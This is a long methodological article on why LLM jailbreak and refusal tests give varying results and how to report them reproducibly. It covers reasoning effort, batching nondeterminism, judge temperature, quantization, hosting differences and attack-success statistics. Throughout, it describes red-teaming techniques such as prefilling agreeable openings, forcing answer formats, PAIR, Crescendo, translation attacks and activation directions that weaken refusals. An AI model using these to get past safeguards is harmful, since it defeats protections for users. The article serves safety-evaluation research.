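Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model should reason before it answers. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 says the setting controls the number of reasoning tokens, but *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) points out that the documentation does not specify how directly it controls the length of the reasoning a user can see. "High" may therefore mean 500 tokens on one request and 20,000 on another. Google's older models instead take a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of tokens. Gemini 3 models have named levels, and a request that sets both a level and a budget returns an error.

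More reasoning can make a model safer. When Fu and colleagues spread a harmful request through a long context, the share of safe answers rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Moving from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning. The model also recognised the harmful aim more often at higher effort. This is a plausible cause of the improvement, but the researchers only observed that the two changes occurred together.

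These requests were hard to recognise as harmful, so the extra reasoning could help the model notice the harm. It may help less when the request is plainly harmful and the model fails for some other reason.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes such a failure. The study trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, then applied it to models' activations as they reasoned about harmful requests. In models that did badly on safety benchmarks, the refusal score dropped abruptly over the last few tokens of the reasoning. In Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3, which do better on those benchmarks, the score hardly dropped and sometimes rose. The weaker models seem to have been heading towards a refusal until just before they answered. If so, letting them reason for longer may not help, because the drop comes at the end.

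This is evidence about an internal signal, and comparing separate models can't show that the drop caused their poor scores. But the signal probably matters. In Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found a single direction in the activations that could be used to weaken refusals of harmful requests or produce refusals of harmless ones.

Asking for reasoning in the prompt is a weaker intervention. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to test prompts for models from four families. The models had been trained to refuse with only a statement of refusal, only an explanation, or both. The added sentence barely changed how often they answered harmless requests that look dangerous, slightly raising the rate in some cases and lowering it in others. The type of refusal used in training mattered more. Models trained only on explanations answered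 many more of the harmless requests, with or without the added sentence, and still answered few harmful ones.

If a tester doesn't set the effort level, the model uses a default, which varies by model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a default of high for Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 but medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, going from medium to high made a difference of about 16 percentage points. A tester who compares Fable and Opus "at default settings" could therefore mistake a difference in effort for a difference between the models.

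Defaults also change between models. OpenAI made medium effort the default with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). With GPT-6 models, a developer can change the effort partway through a conversation, so one transcript may contain answers at two effort levels.

### Fixing the start or the format of an answer

*SORRY-Bench* found that prefilling an answer with an agreeable opening weakens refusals. The opening takes the model past the point at which it would normally refuse. Fixing the format can have a similar effect. Software can enforce a format by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero. If the answer has to be "yes" or "no", for example, the model can't write an ordinary refusal, however likely one would otherwise have been. A format can also hide a refusal from the judge. A model that fills every field of a form with "not available"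 has declined to help, but a search for "I cannot" will miss it. A fairer test includes a field or an option for refusing, and the judge counts its use as a refusal.

Anthropic has restricted both kinds of control. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2026, a request with an answer prefix can return an error. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists replacing prefixes among the changes older code may need for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also reject forced tool use, in which the request requires the model to call a tool instead of replying in words. Safety may not be the main reason for these restrictions, because a model that reasons first can't easily begin with words or a tool call that someone else has chosen.

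### What the current hosted models accept

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's release notes give these rules for four recent models:

| Model | What a tester can change | What the service rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | effort, output limit | turning thinking off, forced tool use |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | effort, output limit | temperature, top-p, top-k, answer prefixes, thinking budgets in tokens |
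| GPT-6 Astra | effort, output limit | temperature, top-p, token probabilities, turning reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | effort, output limit; also temperature, top-p and token probabilities if reasoning is off | temperature, top-p and token probabilities if reasoning is on |

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, also rejects requests to turn reasoning off, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra* page in the software directory TrustList.

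Google lets testers change more of the settings, at least on some models. A sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature, top-p, top-k, a seed and an output limit, and asks for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. The request format also has fields for token probabilities. However, testers can't turn off thinking on Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro, and a particular model may not use every field in the general format.

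The sample request sets the temperature to 0, top-p to 0.95, top-k to 20 and the seed to 5. At temperature 0, the other three settings should have no effect, so a tester who copied the request and reported all four values would be describing random sampling that did not take place.

Hidden reasoning also limits what a tester can observe. Claude Haiku 5.5 thinks by default, but the response leaves out the text of the thinking unless the developer asks for a summary. Without a summary, the tester can see that the model refused, but not whether it identified the harm early in its thinking or only at the end.

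### Repeating older tests

The original HarmBench procedure requires greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. Testers can't follow it on GPT-6 Astra because they can't set a custom temperature or turn off reasoning. They can still send the HarmBench requests, but the score comes from a different procedure, so it isn't comparable with one from 2024.

Other experiments depend even more on the missing controls. Chouldechova and colleagues compared 49 sampling settings, which is impossible on a model that allows only one. Anil and colleagues forecast the effect of long prompts from the probability of a harmful answer, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't report. A tester could estimate that probability by sending the same prompt many times, but an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 would take 100,000 attempts on average to appear once.

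Testers can still vary the temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra, but only with reasoning off. A high-temperature run therefore differs from an ordinary run in both temperature and reasoning, and either could explain a difference in refusals. To separate the two effects, a tester needs a third run with reasoning off and the temperature at its default.

If an old script sends temperature 0 to Claude Haiku 5.5, the service can return an error, which a judge may mistake for a harmless answer. If the script removes the setting and retries after the error, the run finishes normally, and the tester may not notice that it no longer uses greedy decoding.

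Saved conversations cause a different problem, because current Claude models attach blocks of thinking to their answers, and those blocks can be reused only in limited ways. If a team saves a long conversation with Claude Fable 5.2, edits an early message and sends everything back, including a later block of thinking, the service returns an error that alerts the team to the problem.

Other changes give no such warning. When a second team replays a Claude Sonnet 5.5 conversation from an unconnected account, Anthropic's service removes the first team's thinking blocks and the request still succeeds. The same happens when a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to an earlier model. In both cases the visible messages are identical, but the model receives less input than in the original conversation.

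If an attack fails on a new hosted model because the service rejects a setting, the model itself might still be vulnerable. This makes little difference to someone who can only reach the model through that service, but the attack could work if the developer later restores the setting or releases the weights.

Some older results can't be checked on the original service. For example, Fu and colleagues' tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement from its own service on 30 November 2026.

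## Why does the same test give a different result when it is run again?

A tester can repeat a test with the same prompts, settings and model name and still get a different attack success rate. At temperatures above 0, some variation is expected because each run samples new answers. Greedy decoding removes this random sampling, so testers can use it to look for other causes of variation.

### Different answers at temperature 0

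In Larsen's study, the label changed across five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. The wording changed far more often than the label. Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 17.6%.

Some of the label changes came from the judge model, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen looked at the requests with five identical answers, where any difference in labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other requests, it could account for about 50 of the 81, though requests with identical answers may not be typical.

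Hosted models can also give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models, ten times each. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

### How other people's requests change a sum

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of the rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

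The same test can give different answers because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. When the researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

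*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two cores. When the GPU processes one request alone, the software splits the sum to keep both cores busy. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the software adds the two results. When the GPU processes four requests together, each core already has enough work, so it takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers from left to right.

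Suppose that the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −96, and that the computer keeps three significant digits:

| | Request alone | Request with three others |
|---|---|---|
| Order | (a + b) + (c + d) | ((a + b) + c) + d |
| First step | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| Second step | 0.4 − 96 = −95.6 | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| Total | 100 − 95.6 = 4.40 | 100 − 96 = 4.00 |

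The exact total is 4.80, so both results are wrong. Suppose this total is the score of a token that begins a refusal, and a token that begins a helpful answer scores 4.20. With greedy decoding, the model refuses when the request runs alone and complies when it shares a batch, even though the prompt, weights and settings are the same.

The tester can't see the other requests, so the change looks random. Fixing the seed doesn't help because a seed controls only the sampling, as Hydari and Iqbal explain.

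### Why near-ties matter

The effect in this example is unusually large. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect in a real model by running the same text through Qwen2.5-0.5B alone and in a batch of 32. They recorded the gap between the two highest scores at each of 32,640 steps. With float16, a 16-bit number format, the top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%. Each time, the gap was below 0.05, so the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. When they ran the text alone a second time, nothing changed.

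The number format made a large difference. In a later run on another GPU, the top token changed at 45 steps with float16, at 320 with bfloat16 and at none with 32-bit numbers. Both float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits, but bfloat16 stores three fewer binary digits of precision, so its smallest rounding step was exactly 2³ = 8 times as large.

A refusal whose opening leads by 5 is therefore safe from batch effects, since 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no larger than 0.375 even with bfloat16. Requests near the boundary are more exposed. A long answer also passes through many steps, and any one of them may be a near-tie. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 300 tokens would be

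$$1 - (1 - 0.0019)^{300} \approx 43\%$$

Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's hosted models, where answers generated with a fixed seed diverged at only a small number of token positions.

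A quick check can miss the problem. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on the scores when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, it changed the gap at more than half of the steps with batches of 8 or 16, but at none with a batch of 32. The software happened to add numbers in the same order for only some sizes.

### How often batching changes a refusal

When a repeated test produces different wording, the model's behaviour is usually the same. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared greedy answers at batch sizes from 1 to 32. For three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer's labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ability tests. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring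 errors, such as when the model worded the same refusal differently. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%, but that figure depends on one person's reading.

Across 15 models, the automatic rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. On a list of 200 requests, 0.16% is less than one request and 2.39% is about five. The direction of the changes also varied. In the 15-model comparison, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test of mixed batches, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance.

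Larsen's figure of 5% to 12% is much higher, partly because it includes any change among five answers, even from refusal to partial help. Larsen ran the models in batches of 32 but did not vary the batch size, so we can't tell from the study how much of the variation came from batching.

Kadadekar also tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases whose scores had changed before. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 labels changed again. With a setting that keeps the order of addition fixed, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the changes in these small models, but larger models and other serving programs may behave differently.

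### The cost of identical answers

The setting that Kadadekar used relies on batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers about Feynman with such kernels, and all of them were identical.

The fixed order is often not the fastest. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that builds on this work in SGLang, another serving program. The slowdown can also affect people who never asked for identical answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with eleven requests, only one of which needed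 them. All eleven had to use the slower kernels, which reduced the server's total output by 56%.

Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batch instead. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while it generates the answers. One step for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for the ordinary system and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the tokens where the two leading scores are close. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fix only the choices that make the software switch between kernels. They report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Without such protection, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics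 problems.

Another option is to use 32-bit numbers, which take roughly twice the memory and computing time. They make changes much rarer, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that they give no theoretical guarantee against them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model to produce fewer near-ties by penalising small gaps between the top candidates. The share of mathematics answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

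For a small test on one's own computer, the simplest solution is to run the requests one at a time. This doesn't work on a hosted service, where other customers' requests may share the batch. Even a deterministic system guarantees identical answers only on the same setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude from this guarantee any change to the hardware, kernel version, number format or way the model is divided between GPUs.

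### When the judge's verdict varies

A judge that is a language model may sample its verdict, so the same answer can count as harmful in one run and harmless in the next. Monteuuis and colleagues studied this with four attacks, five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. They collected up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if all were "harmful". Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations they compared. For PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

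The fall disappeared at judge temperature 0. This suggests that the judge scored the same answer each time, because new answers could have received different verdicts even from a consistent judge. If so, the fall measures noise in the judge and is little evidence of whether the attack would work a second time.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates success. The fall alone doesn't show this, because ten out of ten is a very strict rule. If the judge calls an answer harmful with probability q, the chance of k harmful verdicts in a row is q^k:

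| q | One verdict | All ten harmful | At least one of ten harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | under 0.1% | 65% |

An answer that the judge calls harmful nine times out of ten is probably harmful, but it fails the strict rule about two times in three. A majority vote would reduce the noise more fairly.

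The largest effect was for Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation. When ten harmful verdicts were required, its success rate was 86% at judge temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. The paper's introduction says that a higher judge temperature "inflates" the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points, but its results show a fall of 15 to 54 points, and the 54-point fall is for ten verdicts. A fall makes more sense, because an answer with q = 0.9 always counts as harmful at temperature 0 but often fails to get ten harmful verdicts in a row at temperature 1.

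The exact sizes are uncertain because the test set had only ten prompts. An appendix describes confidence intervals based on 5,000 runs (1,000 prompts with five seeds each). Ten prompts with five seeds each give only 50 runs, so the intervals should be about ten times as wide. The study is good evidence that judge temperature matters but poor evidence of how much it would matter elsewhere.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the variation but none of the consistent errors. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared a judge at temperature 0 with hand labels. The judge marked 21.1% of one model's answers as harmful, compared with 38.3% in the hand labels. Many answers broke off at the output limit just as the model was starting to comply, and the judge often counted these as harmless.

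### Compressed weights

The model itself may also differ between two runs. People often compress open models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. It usually has the original's name plus a short suffix, which people can easily leave out when they write up the test.

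Kaya compared three small chat models with their compressed copies, using greedy decoding. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the judge counted harmful continuations for 18.0% of requests with the original and 24.2% with the 4-bit copy. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

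The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

To test whether any errors of this size would have the same effect, Kaya added artificial errors to the original weights. Random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse the effect, and doubling them increased it. The change in refusals therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, so it can't be predicted from the number of bits. A 4-bit format called Q4_K_M, made with llama.cpp, had no significant effect on either of the two models that had changed. Kaya also cites an audit in which some compressed models' refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points, while no Q4_K_M copy's rate changed by more than 3.

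Using the 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of requests in the test with supplied openings, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate stayed about the same. A tester should therefore look at both the overall rate and individual requests.

With the 4-bit Llama, the changes did not cancel out. Of the 400 prompts, 54 went from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of prompts, then

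$$\text{labels changed} = \frac{b + c}{n} = \frac{67}{400} = 16.8\% \qquad \text{fall in the rate} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{41}{400} = 10.3\text{ points}$$

If the 67 changes were pure noise, they would split about evenly between the two directions. A simple check is to divide b − c by the square root of b + c, which gives 41/8.2 = 5. Chance alone rarely gives a value above about 2.

### Different hosts, versions and filters

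Many companies may offer the same open model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 companies offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Services with the same model name differed in speed, context length and supported features. Some returned the wrong status code or an empty message when a request failed.

Li and colleagues did not measure refusals or check that every company ran the same weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions differences in performance between hosts of the same open model, and lists chat templates, compression and serving software as likely reasons. All three can affect refusals. If one host ran Kaya's 4-bit Llama and another ran the original, their compliance rates on those jailbreak prompts would differ by about 10 percentage points. It is unclear how common such differences are in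 practice.

The provider of a closed model can change the weights or the filters around them between two tests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested leading models on biology research prompts, found that almost all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy reason code. It concludes that the refusals reflect the route by which a tester reaches the model more than they reflect the weights. Adding or adjusting a filter can change the refusal rate even if the model stays the same.

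Refusals also change between official releases. *RefusalBench* compared three versions of Claude Opus, and the one that refused most was the worst at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a small change between two models released about a year apart. In one test, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%. These versions have different names, so a tester knows that something has changed, but an update under an old name could have a small or large effect without any warning.

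### Telling the causes apart

Before blaming the provider, a tester needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose that a list has n requests, that request i succeeds with probability $p_i$, and that each gets one attempt. The standard deviation of the success rate from run to run is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1 - p_i)}$$

If each of 200 requests has a 0.2 probability of success, the standard deviation of the success rate is 2.8 percentage points, and that of the difference between two runs is 4.0. A gap of 5 points between two such runs is unremarkable. But if 40 of the requests always succeed and the other 160 always fail, the average is the same and the rate doesn't vary between runs, so a gap of 5 points would mean that something had changed. Repeating the test a few times in quick succession shows which case is closer to the truth.

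The check on b and c also works when the model samples its answers. If a request's probability of success, p, stays the same between runs, the request is as likely to go from success to failure as from failure to success, with probability p(1 − p) in each direction. A lopsided split between b and c therefore points to a real change in the model, the filters or the judge. To rule out the judge, the tester can have the same judge label the old and new answers together.

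| Cause | On the tester's own computer | On a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | remove with greedy decoding, or measure with repeated runs | measure with repeated runs; some services allow greedy decoding |
| Batch effects | remove by running one request at a time or using batch-invariant kernels | measure together with sampling |
| Judge randomness | remove with temperature 0 and one answer at a time | measure by judging the same answers twice |
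| Compressed weights | remove by using the original weights, or measure by comparing the two | measure for open models by comparing with the original; otherwise only note |
| New version or filter | remove by keeping the same files | measure the total change by repeating a fixed set of prompts; often only note the cause |
| Different hosts | does not arise | measure by sending the same prompts to each host |

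The comparison between hosts works best if the tester sends the prompts to both during the same hours, because either host is then less likely to make an update between the two runs. With a closed model, the old version may no longer exist, so a tester who didn't repeat the original test at the time may be unable to find out whether a later difference was chance.

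## What must be recorded for someone else to reproduce a finding?

A red-team report may claim that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one system is safer than another. Each claim needs a fuller record than the one before.

To show that a failure can happen, a tester needs one harmful answer and the exact input and settings that produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The record should also give the number of attempts. If the answer appeared once in 500 tries, a second tester who tries ten times has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

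A claim about a rate also needs the full list of requests, why they were chosen, every attempt (including refusals and errors) and the rule for what counts as a success. A comparison needs all of this for both systems, plus evidence that the two rates measure the same thing.

### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. These figures would clearly not show that the new treatment is better if the first measured survival over two years and the second over three. Attack success rates often differ in what they measure too, but this is harder to see.

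Their framework separates a rate from the quantity that it estimates, which they call the attack success probability, α. To define α, a tester has to specify:

- the success criterion s, which settles what really counts as a harmful answer
- the goal distribution 𝒟, the whole range of harmful requests that the claim is about
- the conditions, such as what an attacker knows, can change and can afford
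- the aggregation, for example one-shot or best-of-K

For unaltered requests with one attempt each, the quantity and its estimate are

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P;\varphi);P) = 1\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i;\varphi);P_i)$$

The estimate uses an imperfect judge J in place of s, and a list of n requests in place of 𝒟.

Two attack success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the quantities they are meant to measure, their αs (conceptual coherence), and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own α (measurement validity). A best-of-392 rate and a one-shot rate don't meet the first condition, however good the judge is. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives more precise estimates of quantities that shouldn't be compared.

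A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two testers would agree on the result, but the result would be irrelevant to safety.

### When the judge makes different mistakes on different systems

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly labels harmful, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The expected one-shot rate is then

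$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, both systems have an α of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The published rates imply these errors:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 percentage points less safe, although the systems are equally safe. If the tester knows the judge's error rates for each system, rearranging the formula recovers the true value:

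$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers from each system, and from each attack if the tester compares attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues say this happens too rarely. They cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

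The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate far more than these examples suggest. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One attack, which translates the request into a less common language, had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model that scored how useful the answer was. It ranked first with two of the judges and last with the third. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

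Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A judge's accuracy on single answers is therefore not enough for a best-of-K test.

### A record for one harmless finding

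Suppose that a tester asks Heron-8B-Chat, an invented open model, whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and that the model sometimes chooses the moon. A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | under these settings, about 2% of answers to this question say that the moon is bigger |
| Model | Heron-8B-Chat, revision 3f9c2e, original 16-bit weights |
| Host | the tester's own computer, one A100 GPU, vLLM 0.6.3, one request at a time |
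| Tokeniser and chat template | the files from the same revision, unchanged |
| Input | a saved list of 29 token numbers: 11 for the template's default system message, 10 for the question and 8 for the other markers |
| Length | 29 tokens in a window of 8,192, nothing cut |
| Sampling | temperature 1.0, then top-p at 0.9; top-k and min-p off; seeds 1 to 200 |
| Output | at most 128 tokens, no prefilled opening, no fixed format, no reasoning mode |
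| Attempts | 200, a number chosen in advance; no errors or retries |
| Judge | Heron-Judge, revision 81b0d4, temperature 0, instructions saved; one person also read every answer without seeing the labels |
| Result | the judge flagged 5 answers and the person confirmed 4 of them; the person found no others |
| Date | 1 December 2026, 14:00 to 14:20 UTC |
| Raw outputs | all 200 answers as text and token numbers, with stop reasons and both sets of labels |

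The revision is a code that identifies the exact version of the files. The entry for attempts shows that the tester chose the number in advance, because stopping at the first failure tends to overstate how often failures occur.

A tester using a hosted service can't fill in every row. The weights, hardware and exact tokens may be unknown, and writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving a blank. The tester can still save the full request and response, the model name the service returned, the host, the token counts and the stop reason.

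Larsen's study reports much of this. Its settings table lists the versions of vLLM, PyTorch and CUDA, the GPU, the batch size, all five seeds, the output limit and the temperatures of both judges. However, it gives the chat template only as "Model default" and lists no revision for the model files. If a developer later changes the template, a reader of the table will not know which version the study used.

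### How many attempts are enough?

If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, n independent attempts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 answers two common questions. If a tester has seen no failures in n attempts, the upper 95% bound on p is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

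$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Attempts without a failure | Upper 95% bound on p | | True p | Attempts for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 3.0% | | 5% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A hundred refusals in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a service that receives the same request a million times could give almost 30,000 harmful answers.

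In the invented finding, 4 failures in 200 attempts give a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5.0% by the Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small rates. If a second tester sees only one failure in 200 attempts, that doesn't refute the claim, because with a true rate of 2% there is a 9% chance of seeing one failure or none.

These calculations apply to one request. A claim about harmful requests in general needs many different requests, and extra attempts at the same ones are a poor substitute. With n requests drawn at random from the range of interest and K attempts at each, the standard error of the average success rate is

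$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}}$$

The first term comes from differences between requests, and only more requests can reduce it. Suppose that half of all requests have a p of 0.4 and the rest a p of 0. A tester who collects 1,000 answers could use them in two ways:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, 1 attempt each | 1.3 percentage points |
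| 20 requests, 50 attempts each | 4.6 percentage points |

A tester who treated the 1,000 answers in the bottom row as independent would report less than a third of the true uncertainty.

Attacks that search for a good prompt add another source of variation, because a second search may find a different prompt. Nguyen and colleagues point out that collecting many answers within one run does not repeat the whole procedure. They ran their full experiment only once, so they make no claims of statistical significance.

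NIST has noticed similar problems in ordinary benchmarks. Its *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting results may mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The publication it introduces recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each test item separately. In a test with 22 hosted language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that these statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

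### Does the temperature have to be reported?

Monteuuis and colleagues' minimum checklist includes the judge's temperature, the number of harmful verdicts required, and how many times in a row a prompt had to succeed before the attack accepted it. The checklist omits the target model's temperature, but Larsen makes the number of samples depend on that temperature.

Monteuuis and colleagues' own paper gives reasons to doubt this choice. In the methods section, they criticise other studies for leaving out the temperature, and describe a hypothetical jailbreak whose success rate rises from 10% to 40% because of temperature alone. The checklist also includes the number of verdicts, although this affected success rates only somewhat more than temperature did.

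The experiment used only ten prompts, so it was also too small to show that temperature has no effect. Even if all 50 runs behind each rate were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 50% would be about 20 percentage points. The data give some support to the narrower claim that the ranking of the attacks stayed the same at each temperature tested.

Larsen's advice rests on how often a small sample of answers from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority label of five:

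| Temperature | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is reasonable for finding out what the model usually does, but the three answers are compared with the majority of a set of five that includes them, so the agreement looks higher than it would with fresh answers.

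The advice doesn't work for rare failures. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, all three answers will be refusals in 86% of tests. Those refusals match the majority label, so Larsen's measure counts them as correct, even though the tester has missed the failure. The tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The evidence therefore favours reporting the temperature, because it affects how much the answers vary and so how many answers a tester needs. Recording it takes one line.

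### How closely do repeated attacks match the published rates?

Researchers have built shared tools, such as HarmBench, so that each team needn't write its own test. JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, focuses on runnable attack files and fixed test settings. These tools remove many accidental differences, but as He and colleagues note, attacks can still get different numbers of attempts even when they share a list and judge.

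*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models read a paper about an attack and write code to run it. The researchers repeated 30 attacks under settings as close as possible to the originals. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

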